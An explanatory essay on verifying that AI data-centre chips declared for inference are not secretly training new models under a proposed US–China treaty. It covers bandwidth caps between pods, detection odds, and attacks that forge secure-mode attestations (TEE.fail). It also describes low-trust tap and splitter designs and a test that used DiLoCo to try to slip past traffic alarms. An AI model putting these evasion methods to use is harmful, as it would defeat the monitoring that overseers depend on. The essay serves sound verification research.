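# Checking quickly, without trusting existing chips, that AI data centers are not training new models

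## What is to be checked, and by whom

Inference verification means checking that AI chips declared for running finished models are used only for that, and not to train new ones. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve it. Researchers study inference verification mainly as part of a proposed agreement between rival governments, especially the United States and China, to stop or slow the training of more powerful AI while still allowing the use of existing AI.

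Nobody has signed such an agreement, but drafts exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to building superintelligence. Under their text, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from inspectors with access to the code and data. Existing services could continue, but further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, which would limit how much a state could improve them.

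Once large training stops, and the smaller permitted runs happen in front of inspectors, most of the remaining AI chips would be declared as inference chips. The obvious way to hide a forbidden training run would be to declare its chips as inference chips too, since the same chips do both jobs and an owner can switch between them by loading different software. Scher and colleagues therefore begin their monitoring of chips by asking whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that telling workloads apart by outside measurements such as power use would be difficult if a state is trying to fool the inspector.

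Checking that the chips are switched off is much easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, and the draft treaty likewise requires owners to power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. So if inference verification failed, the two states could shut down their data centers instead of having to trust each other. Few governments would want to do that, and a good check would let them avoid it.

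The inspectors would check only for training, although running models can also do harm, and a model good enough at AI research could help design its successor. Scher and colleagues argue that it is far easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They also argue that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their ordinary use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Negotiators would have to reassess this second claim for the models running when they signed. If it no longer held, they would also need controls on inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

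### What moves inside a data center

Telling the two activities apart depends on how an AI data center is built. Each chip has its own fast memory. Operators mount chips in servers and stack the servers in racks. Josh Clymer estimates in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that a present-day rack holds the equivalent of roughly 100 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing. Dense copper wiring joins the chips within a rack, separate high-speed cables join the racks to one another, and slower connections link the building to users.

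A large model does not fit on one chip, so the operator spreads it over many, which must constantly exchange intermediate results while the model runs. Slowing that exchange would also slow the permitted service. Proposals therefore leave the innermost links unrestricted and set a boundary around a pod, which is a group of closely linked chips, often a single rack, large enough to run the declared model by itself. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very little capacity to the outside. The inspector is concerned with what crosses the pod's boundary, which is easier to follow with a model small enough to write down.

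Suppose that a model has three weights, 0.50, 1.00 and −0.20, and that two pods each hold a copy. To train it, the operator gives each pod a different batch of text. The first pod computes that changing the weights by +0.02, −0.02 and 0 would have improved its predictions of its text. For its own text, the second pod computes changes of 0, −0.02 and +0.04. Each list of changes is called a gradient here, although in mathematics the gradient points the opposite way and the program scales it before applying it. The pods send each other their lists, apply the average, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.02, so that both copies have weights 0.51, 0.98 and −0.18, and start on the next batch. If they skipped the exchange, the copies would end up with different weights, and the operator would be training two separate models on half the text each.

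A gradient has one number for every weight, so a real one contains billions of numbers, and a real run repeats the exchange thousands of times or more. The operator also periodically saves the current weights, here 0.51, 0.98 and −0.18, to disk as a checkpoint. Anyone who has the checkpoint can resume training from that point, or run the model as it is, on any suitable machine.

During inference the weights stay fixed, so two pods serving the same model do not need to exchange gradients. Questions enter a pod and answers leave it as text, which is tiny next to a gradient. In one of Clymer's examples, a gradient takes up 10 gigabytes. The simplest idea in the field is therefore to limit the bandwidth between pods so that text can get through but gradients cannot.

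Reinforcement learning spoils the neatness of this. In reinforcement learning a model improves by attempting tasks and having the attempts scored. Say the operator wants a better programmer. The model writes eight solutions to the same exercise, a test program runs them, and two pass. Each scored attempt is a rollout. The operator then computes corrections that make the model more likely to write solutions like the two that passed, applies them, and uses the new weights to write the next set. Only the correcting step is training in the narrow sense. Writing the eight solutions is inference, the same kind of calculation as answering a customer, and as Clymer stresses, producing and scoring rollouts makes up a large part of the whole. An operator can put the two halves on different pods, with these flows between them:

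| What the pod is doing | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Text, and the other pods' gradients at every step | Its own gradient at every step, now and then a checkpoint |
| Inference for users | Questions | Answers |
| Writing rollouts | Tasks, and a fresh checkpoint every so often | Rollouts |
| Correcting weights from rollouts | Rollouts, and gradients from its neighbors | Gradients, and new checkpoints |

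The pod that generates rollouts never sends or receives gradients. Its traffic differs from that of honest service only in the checkpoints it receives and in which model generated the text it sends. Much of the argument over whether traffic limits can work concerns that row of the table.

### The two parties

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover must show that it complies, and the verifier checks. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China play both roles, each verifying the other's data centers. A central technical body coordinates the work but does not replace the two states' own efforts. A training run in the monitored range needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site. Relying on a neutral third party would be simpler, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of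 Frontier AI* notes that one trusted by everyone may be hard to find.

Private companies own most of the data centers to be checked. The check treats these companies as part of the prover because researchers worry about a government helping its companies cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume that evasion attempts come from states with ample money and skill.

The verifier fears a hidden training run, and the prover fears that inspectors will take its model weights, its code or its customers' data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes confidentiality a condition of any acceptable method. Ideally, the verifier should learn whether the declaration is true and very little else.

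Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. No check of this kind gives certainty, so how much detection is enough depends on what sort of cheater one expects.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the standard model for cases like this one. Cryptographers had previously worked with two kinds of opponent, a semi-honest party, which follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, and a malicious party, which may do anything. Assuming a semi-honest party gives only weak protection, but protecting against a malicious one is inefficient. Aumann and Lindell added a third kind between the two, the covert adversary, which will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought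 this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the verifier catches the cheating, *C* the cost to the cheater of being caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even if caught. If getting caught also takes the gain away, the cheater collects *G* only with probability 1 − *p*, and the condition relaxes to *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*. With a gain of 10 and an even chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 20 if the cheater keeps the gain when caught, but only 10 if it doesn't. Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction and compare it to a bank robber who may or may not keep the money after his arrest. For AI, whether the cheater keeps the gain depends on when it is caught. A state caught in the second week of a training run has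 gained almost nothing, while one caught after the run has a finished model, and copies of the weights may be anywhere.

An open attacker does not mind discovery, so *C* is zero and no value of *p* will deter it. The verifier would have to make cheating physically impossible. Against a covert adversary, the verifier needs only a fair chance of noticing, because that chance grows as checks are repeated. A check with a 2% chance of catching a forbidden run on any given day will catch it within 90 days about 84% of the time, provided that the days are independent. They may not be, since a trick that defeats the equipment one day could well defeat it the next. This is one reason to want several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ones, from devices on the cables to whistleblowers and espionage, and a cheater would have to spend months evading every one in use.

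Modest odds of detection also take little computation, at least in cryptography. In one construction by Aumann and Lindell, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens all but one to check whether they were prepared correctly. With three copies and a matching precaution for the inputs, the second party catches a cheat at least half the time, and with ten copies, about nine times in ten. The three-copy version is slower by only a constant factor than a method that assumes both parties follow the rules. Checking a random sample of a data center's output saves work in much the same way.

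The weak point of the argument is *G*. A government that believes superintelligence would give it lasting dominance may value the gain so highly that no plausible penalty outweighs it, and one that expects its rivals to do nothing will estimate *C* as close to zero. A state may also stop hiding its violations. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones, which they leave to sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures.

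### How short the notice is

"Short notice" here means a few weeks to about a year, using the chips already in the racks. The lower end is based on the treaty timeline from Scher and colleagues, who give states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. They think intelligence services could locate the largest data centers within days or weeks. The upper end comes from Clymer, who asks whether engineers could install each method securely with one year of lead time.

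The need to check quickly rules out waiting for better chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated verification features built into chips would take a few years to develop and spread through enough of the world's stock. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop features that would hold up against a covertly cheating state, plus one to two years to retrofit them. Devices outside the chip, on a cable or a power line, avoid some of that delay because technicians can add them to machines already in service. They are not ready either, as Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or to face serious attempts to break them. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

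### Finding, checking and responding

An agreement would need three separate jobs done, and inference verification is only one of them.

The parties must find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this job further into tracking new chips as they leave the factory and locating undeclared old ones. They consider the tracking feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

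The parties must also use inference verification to check what the declared chips do. Baker and colleagues split this into checking whether the declared model produced the outputs that the prover attributes to it, and whether the declared work accounts for everything that the known data centers did. A prover could pass the first check and fail the second by serving its customers honestly with half of its chips and training on the other half.

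Finally, somebody must respond when a check fails. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study, and Koopmanschap and Barten separate the technical mechanisms from the institution that settles disputes and punishes violations. But some devices both check compliance and enforce it. A low-bandwidth cable between two pods hampers a forbidden training run even if nobody is watching, and a remote switch that turns off suspect chips is both a penalty and a safeguard. Baker and colleagues call for particular care with mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use.

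The three jobs depend on one another. Even a perfect check on declared chips achieves little if a state has enough undeclared chips to train on, and the cost *C* in the inequality above is large only if the cheater expects a strong response.

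## Why a treaty check might trust no existing chip

When Josh Clymer published *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a reader suggested other ways to catch a forbidden training run. Inspectors could read a company's internal documents, or run their own code on its machines to confirm that each chip held a registered model and had no room left to train a new one. Clymer replied that such measures were valid, but that he had considered only mechanisms that are enforced by hardware and require no trust in existing hardware. He thought this was the right standard for international agreements, but did not argue for it.

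A mechanism is hardware-enforced if physical devices or connections impose it, whatever software the inspected party runs. For example, an unplugged cable carries no data, whatever program runs at either end. Monitoring code on the company's own machines fails this condition because the company controls the machines and can feed the code false readings. The second condition rules out relying on the chips already in the racks, or on the servers and network equipment around them. It allows new devices that the parties build or examine for the purpose.

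Some mechanisms meet only one of the two conditions. Many recent chips have a secure mode, built into the hardware, that is supposed to report accurately what the chip is running. The hardware enforces this mode, but the verifier has to trust the chip's report. Reading documents avoids relying on any chip but has no physical enforcement.

Naci Cankaya (2026) gives the fullest argument for a standard like Clymer's in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft he published to get corrections from specialists. He plans for the worst case, in which each government works with all of its companies, the prover is cheating, and the verifier is trying to steal secrets.

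Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese data center full of Nvidia chips. The Americans may worry that the owner has tampered with the chips since buying them, and the Chinese may worry that Washington had Nvidia add a backdoor that leaks secrets. If a Chinese company made the chips, the Americans also have to worry about the manufacturer. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from its own.

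### Nobody can prove that a chip is clean

A state could interfere with a chip at the factory, in transit or after installation. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governing hardware reliably often requires verifying that it has no built-in way around the rules. In their sketch, full coverage would mean checking at the factories that chips match their designs, keeping custody records along the supply chain, and reviewing the design of all the equipment in a data center. They offer this to show the size of the problem and admit that parts of it are unrealistic. Inspectors can no longer observe the manufacture of chips that are already installed.

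Inspecting the finished chip doesn't prove it is trustworthy either. Baker and colleagues list scanning a chip's layout and checking it against the written design as an open research problem. Even if the two matched perfectly, the chip could contain a kind of sabotage that Cankaya cites. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers showed that changing the dopants alone could create a hidden flaw, known as a hardware trojan. The trojan adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and Cankaya describes it as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. This isn't evidence that anyone has sabotaged an AI chip, but it means that finding nothing in an inspection is only weak evidence that a chip is safe.

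Nuclear arms control has long faced the same problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the owner will not reveal its design. Engineers therefore built devices that measure the object and show the inspector only a yes or a no, which works only if both sides trust the electronics inside. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to make such electronics and have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". CIVET, one of the devices he describes, used software that the two sides developed together and hardware simple enough to inspect fully, but nobody can simplify an existing AI chip that far.

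Governments could instead order a new chip with a fully open design. Cankaya advises researchers to give this low priority, at least for anything as complex as a general-purpose processor or an AI chip. Some air-defense networks use chips with hardened supply chains, but he notes that national security agencies need years and expensive infrastructure to secure certain processors to their own satisfaction. A chip for a treaty would have to satisfy two rival agencies.

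### Attacks on secure modes

Chip makers already sell what looks like a solution. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a secure mode works on a current Nvidia system. The hardware encrypts the links between chips, and it encrypts memory with keys that the operator's system software never holds. When a program starts, the hardware measures which software has loaded and signs the measurement. A distant party can check the signature, which traces back to the manufacturer, before trusting the machine.

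Under a treaty, a chip could in principle sign a statement that it was running only the declared model. Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing. But the signature can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such signing keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and officially trustworthy, which let them sign any statement they liked. They used a device that sits on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They built it from secondhand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work with no protection, and presented a report from another computer's Nvidia chip as their own. A cheating state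 would similarly want to train a model on its chips while giving inspectors a valid certificate for something else.

The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail in October 2025, weeks after other researchers released two similar attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, to a shared weakness in how the processors encrypt their memory. Fixing it would require a hardware change. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can repair the processors already in use.

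A treaty check cannot rely on a data center's guards to prevent either attack, because the company that runs the data center is part of the prover, and so are its guards. Both attacks require someone to install a device inside the server, so *TEE Anchor* credits tightly guarded data centers with higher resistance. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope for their secure modes, and Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, which is reasonable advice for a bank that rents servers.

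Joint guards would help only from the day they arrived. Any keys the owner had already extracted would keep producing valid signatures until somebody noticed and canceled them. Guards would also do little to stop software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root secret behind the keys used to authenticate the machine.

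Chuang and colleagues broke the processors that work alongside the AI chips, but did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. The software attack affects only one generation of AMD processors, and later designs may fix both flaws. But a check on short notice has to use existing machines. If hobbyists can forge a machine's certificate with $1,000 of equipment, a verifier should assume that a government can too.

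### A check made of parts that both sides can inspect

In Cankaya's alternative, the only parts that both governments must trust are simple enough for both to examine, such as pieces of glass. All processing happens on chips that one side trusts, while the other side, which doesn't have to trust them, watches what comes out.

The easiest case to follow is a message leaving the building. The verifier installs a network tap in the prover's data center, which copies passing traffic and sends the verifier short fingerprints of it, called hashes. The prover fears that the tap will smuggle out stolen data along with the hashes. The verifier fears that the prover will alter the hashes on the way. Cankaya deals with both fears in five steps:

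1. The tap computes a hash and sends it out as light through an optical fiber.
2. A passive splitter divides the light, so that the prover receives an exact copy of the message. The simplest kind consists of two glass fibers with their cores fused together.
3. The prover computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic. If the two differ, the tap is sending something it should not.
4. The message passes through a gateway that belongs to the prover. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which it sends in batches or at random moments. This strips out anything that the tap might have hidden in the timing or the color of the light.
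5. A second splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the verifier's device, which confirms that the gateway changed nothing.

The splitters contain no logic that anyone could have reprogrammed, and either side can inspect them under a microscope. If proper inspection requires cutting a part open, Cankaya wants parts that technicians can swap while the system runs, so that either side can pick one at any time and take it to a laboratory.

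The verifier has to send requests to the checking equipment, such as which pieces of recorded traffic to examine, and the prover wants to be sure that nothing comes back along the same line. An optical isolator on the line lets light through in one direction only. As further protection, the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. The prover also watches both sides of the isolator through splitters, so it would see any light traveling the wrong way.

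Somebody could bypass the splitters and one-way links by running a second cable around them, so the design also needs enclosures. Standards already exist for rooms that hold state secrets, but Cankaya considers such rooms inadequate for mass deployment and lists quick, cheap enclosures for whole data centers as an open problem.

### Checking the calculations

A splitter can't show whether a recorded answer came from the declared model. To check that, someone has to rerun the model on a sample of the recorded inputs, using powerful computers that can read the prover's secrets. Cankaya puts these computers in a sealed room inside the prover's data center, with at least three separate sets of machines from different supply chains. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another, and a third party the last.

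All three sets receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. The prover cannot get a false all-clear by corrupting its own set, because the verifier's set would produce a different result. The verifier's set also cannot send out stolen weights, because the other two would not produce the same output. The third set can help show which machine is at fault in a dispute. It doesn't need to belong to a neutral party whom everyone trusts, because each government can block a false result with its own machines.

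Engineers in aviation, railways and spaceflight have long compared the outputs of redundant computers, mostly to catch faults. Protection against sabotage has been tested less, and it depends on the machines not sharing the same weaknesses. One design that Cankaya cites, SAFER PATH, calls for physically diverse processors, but its builders demonstrated it with 30 identical cores on a single chip.

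The verifier can also still learn a little by causing faults on purpose. Suppose its machine secretly searches a customer's file for a name and returns a wrong result if it finds it. The three results no longer match, so no result leaves the room, but the verifier learns from the missing result that the name was there. Each such fault reveals one bit of information, a single yes or no. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

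Each side may also not fully trust its own fast machines, because running a large model takes AI chips with complicated software. If China is the verifier, for example, it may have to rerun an American model on Nvidia chips. Cankaya's solution is to split the work between a small, simple device that the government trusts, which he calls the instructor, and a fast machine that it doesn't trust, which he calls the executor.

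Suppose the prover's records list 0.31, −0.07 and 0.52 as internal values that the declared model computed while answering a certain question. The instructor gives the executor the question and the model but withholds the three values. The executor runs the model and returns its own values, and the instructor compares them with the recorded ones. Because the executor can't copy the recorded values, it has to run the calculation to get them right. Comparing a few numbers is simple enough for a device whose logic engineers can verify mathematically.

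Withholding the answer works less well against a chip rigged beforehand, for instance to return a particular false result whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The main protection is then the other sets of machines in the room, but they protect much less if all their executors come from the same manufacturer. That could easily happen, because few companies make advanced AI chips.

The trusted part of such an arrangement can be very small. Cankaya points to an earlier system, TrustGuard, in which a sentry repeats a processor's arithmetic and holds back any output that doesn't match. Its builders tested it in simulation and made a prototype sentry from 3,543 lines of hardware design code. But TrustGuard assumed that everyone trusts the one sentry, an assumption Cankaya's three sets of machines are meant to avoid.

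### Sorting the mechanisms

The table below applies Clymer's two conditions to the main mechanisms. The last column lists what the verifier still has to rely on.

| Mechanism | Hardware-enforced? | Needs no trust in existing chips? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging cables between pods | Yes | Yes | Nobody adds another connection |
| Traffic limiters outside the servers | Yes | Yes, if the limiters are new | Sound limiters, with no way around them |
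| Taps with recomputation | Yes, for the recording | Yes, if new or cross-checked machines do the checking | All traffic passes the taps |
| Memory tests | Yes, if a separate device asks and times the questions | Yes, since a false or late answer counts as a failure | Knowing how much memory each machine has |
| Monitoring software on the prover's machines | No | No | The prover's machines report honestly |
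| Secure modes of existing chips | Yes | No | An honest manufacturer and secret keys |
| Inspectors reading documents | No | Yes | Complete documents and honest staff |

Some of these answers depend on how engineers build the mechanism. A traffic limit that the prover sets in its own network switches would fail both conditions, because the prover could change the setting at any time. The same limit would pass if a new device enforced it on a cable that inspectors can see. A memory test likewise fails if the prover's own server measures how long the answer took.

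### What the verifier still has to trust

A check that doesn't trust chips has to rely more on people. In Cankaya's design, someone has to continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cables of the taps, and the people who enter the data center, including which devices they touch. Sensors monitor the servers for suspicious radio signals or sounds, and inspectors examine the optical parts and the sensors at random. Cankaya doubts that seals, cameras or similar devices will replace physical guarding against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. Because guards and inspectors can be bribed or threatened, he suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

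Trusting guards may still be preferable to trusting chips. A bribed guard compromises one building, and a surprise inspection by another team may expose him. A trojan in a chip's design could be in every copy of the chip, in every data center, and inspectors might never find it.

The verifier also needs to know what each machine contains. Limiting the cable between two pods achieves nothing if one of the servers has an undeclared radio, and a memory test can be wrong if a machine has more memory than its owner declared. Clymer gives this as a reason to doubt that memory wipes are practical, since verifiers may not know about all of a developer's hardware, and some memory may be visible only to the chip's own firmware. Inspectors would therefore have to open machines and count the parts. They would need to establish that no part can store or send much data unnoticed, but they would not need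 to prove that each part is free of trojans.

A building probably can't be sealed perfectly, because servers give off radio waves and send faint signals down their power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping these leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a 10-gigabyte gradient would take about two and a half years to leak out. The sealed checking room needs far stricter protection, because the verifier's programmable machines there process the prover's weights and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room may be as small as three racks, which makes this level of protection more practical there than across a whole data center.

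The equipment must also be installed correctly, a stage Cankaya's draft does not cover. He lists as open questions how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and what alarm to use when two sides' processors disagree. A cheater could also secretly build a replica of the whole system and practice an attack on it until the attack worked reliably, before trying it on the real system.

Finally, a mismatch does not prove cheating, because a cosmic ray can change a bit and checking software can misjudge an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but a verifier that accepts every excuse lets a cheater pass off a failed attempt as a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal rate of false alarms before the system goes live, and to agree on a series of steps for deciding whether a mismatch came from error or malice.

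### Whether so much distrust is necessary

People who expect ordinary inspections to work consider all of this excessive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares AI to nuclear power plants and banks, where inspectors question employees and examine the premises by hand. It argues that with enough simple techniques of this kind, inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Such methods would also be ready sooner. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to start because they need no new technology.

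The objection is strongest within a single country. A government that regulates its own companies can search their offices, protect employees who come forward and prosecute executives who lie. A company that wants to hide a training run usually can't order Nvidia to build a trojan for it, and it has less to gain from cheating than a state that hopes for lasting dominance. Monitoring software and secure modes could be good enough there, despite their known flaws. They may also be good enough for a modest international agreement, such as one that only requires states to report large training runs.

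The reply is that a government inspected by a rival controls the witnesses. Harack and colleagues see severe limits to interviews and whistleblowing when the stakes are high, because the inspected government can keep inspectors away from anyone who saw a violation, or give secret work only to loyal people. They find that states can verify some kinds of agreement with existing hardware, but they do not include rules on data center computation among these. They expect that states could verify such rules after a few years of serious effort, partly through new, narrow-purpose devices in the data centers.

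The cost is harder to judge. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a check only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He believes engineers could assemble most of his system from off-the-shelf parts, except perhaps the instructors. The design also saves money by planning only for a covert adversary. But the percentages are targets for a system that has not been built, and its price could rise as engineers find and fix weaknesses.

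Cankaya is also more open to using existing chips than Clymer's second condition suggests. He opposes relying on signing keys and tamper-evident seals alone, but allows them as extra safeguards. A treaty could therefore collect signed reports from the chips' secure modes alongside the evidence from the taps. A cheater would then have to forge those too, and the verifier would lose little if the reports proved worthless.

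For a ban on training between the United States and China, Clymer's standard seems right for whatever evidence the agreement mainly depends on. Each state's security would depend on the result, and the other state would own the machines and have years to prepare. The published attacks show that existing secure modes are too weak to provide that evidence. Whether simpler devices could provide it depends on whether they would slow down training.

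## The case for limits on data traffic alone

The simplest such device is a limiter on the cables between pods. It counts the bytes that pass and holds back any above a fixed allowance. It doesn't need to read them, so the owner can encrypt everything and the verifier learns almost nothing about the model or its users. (Other proposals record the traffic itself, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) does where a whole cluster connects to the outside.) The two governments don't have to agree on who builds the limiter. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, suggests that each side could put its own device on the same cable, one after the other, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

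The idea started in 2024, when Kulp and colleagues suggested that manufacturers sell new AI chips in a "fixed set", a small group wired tightly together that the buyer couldn't easily link to other chips. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use, by changing the network equipment around them. Each pod would get a physical switch between normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, and a very low speed, such as 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the switch's position by camera or on surprise visits. The owner could flip it back if the agreement ended, which makes the measure easier to accept but also easy to break openly.

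Unplugging cables can help prevent training without any new device. AI data centers have a back-end network just for traffic between chips. *AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (Varble and Soundar, 2026) describes how training fills this network with large, synchronized bursts of data. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer puts the speed between racks at about 400 gigabytes per second and proposes replacing these cables with ordinary copper ones that carry about 100 megabytes per second (MB/s). A 10-gigabyte gradient would still cross such a cable in under two minutes, so he also considers limiters set a thousand times lower, at 100 kilobytes per second (KB/s).

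### Gradients against text

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient is 1.34 terabytes. Each copy of the model sends one gradient and receives one back per step, about 2.7 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, each copy must transfer roughly 10^11 bytes per second.

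Inference moves only tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. With current hardware, each chip serving DeepSeek-R1 handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second. A rack of 72 chips therefore handles at most about 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 MB/s at two bytes per token. Training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic.

Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. They estimated 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes per second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. They assumed inference ran at about 310 tokens per second per chip, while the newer estimate assumes 10,000, which explains much of the difference between the two estimates. As chips serve text faster, a pod running only inference needs more traffic and the gap narrows, though it is still very wide.

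An operator could use fewer training steps by basing each on more text, but only up to a point, beyond which extra text in a step adds almost nothing. Clymer estimates that a strong model still needs at least thousands of steps, one after another. At 100 KB/s, a 10-gigabyte gradient takes 28 hours to send, so even a thousand steps would take more than three years.

### Where to set the cap

Clymer bases his cap on Google's traffic. In late 2025, Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 30,000 racks of 100, and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is 16 billion tokens per rack per month, or about 6,200 per second. (He writes 12 billion "every second", which is a slip, since that would be tens of gigabytes of text per second.) At three or four bytes of text per token, each rack takes in about 20 KB/s, the figure Clymer uses. His cap of 100 KB/s is five times that.

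This average probably understates what a busy rack needs, because some of Google's chips were presumably training models or idle, and the racks that served customers handled more than their share. The fully loaded rack in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate would need 14 times Clymer's cap. Compression could make up some of the difference. Scher and Thiergart think it could reduce text to less than one bit per token, and at one bit per token the same rack would need 90 KB/s. That seems optimistic for new text, although the long histories that AI agents send repeatedly should compress well. If text can't be compressed that much, the operators of the fastest racks would have to serve fewer customers, or the parties would have to agree on a cap nearer 1 MB/s.

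The published proposals differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Clymer suggests a limit of 100 KB/s, Scher and Thiergart 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second), Sarbakysh and Moskvin 1 MB/s, and Lucid 125 MB/s (1 gigabit per second). For each limit, the table shows how long it takes to send a full gradient for DeepSeek-R1 and a 3-gigabyte checkpoint.

| Cap per pod | 3-gigabyte checkpoint | 1.34-terabyte gradient |
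|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 8.3 hours | 155 days |
| 125 KB/s | 6.7 hours | 124 days |
| 1 MB/s | 50 minutes | 15.5 days |
| 125 MB/s | 24 seconds | 3 hours |

A checkpoint can be as small as 3 gigabytes if developers split a 100-gigabyte model into about 32 independent parts and give each rack one part. The time needed to send a checkpoint matters most for pods that write rollouts.

The lower caps also slow down honest operators, who have to load the permitted model before they can run it. At Scher and Thiergart's cap, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days, so they would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Without further checks this would be a serious loophole, since a 1.34-terabyte gradient crosses a 400-gigabit cable in 27 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong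 to a permitted model and then pass them on. Loading requires only incoming data to move fast, so the limit on outgoing data could stay in place throughout.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method on real hardware and published their results in July 2026. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit cable, and measured the traffic between the servers under different kinds of work. Aaron Scher, who had helped develop the proposal, supervised the project.

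Training produced 2 to 3 GB/s of data traffic, both for a standard model with 8 billion weights and for a smaller one built from several specialized parts. Answering text questions with a 70-billion-weight model took about 10 KB/s. Generating images and video also took far less traffic than training, though it had been a concern because the files are much larger than text. Image generation peaked near 700 KB/s, and video needed less because each clip takes so long to compute.

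They concluded that an alarm at 1 MB/s would separate training from inference on their machines, and added a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A popular image service sending a constant 700 KB/s would stay below the first limit but set off the second alarm, because it would send 2.5 gigabytes an hour.

Then they tried to get past their own alarms with DiLoCo, a training method that Google researchers introduced in 2023. In DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging data with the others. The pods then share only the total change in each weight since the last exchange. For example, if one of two pods has raised a certain weight by 0.30 after 500 steps and the other has raised it by 0.10, then in the simplest version both reset the weight to its starting value, add the average change of 0.20, and begin another 500 steps.

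With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. The cable was idle most of the time, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the 1 MB/s alarm threshold.

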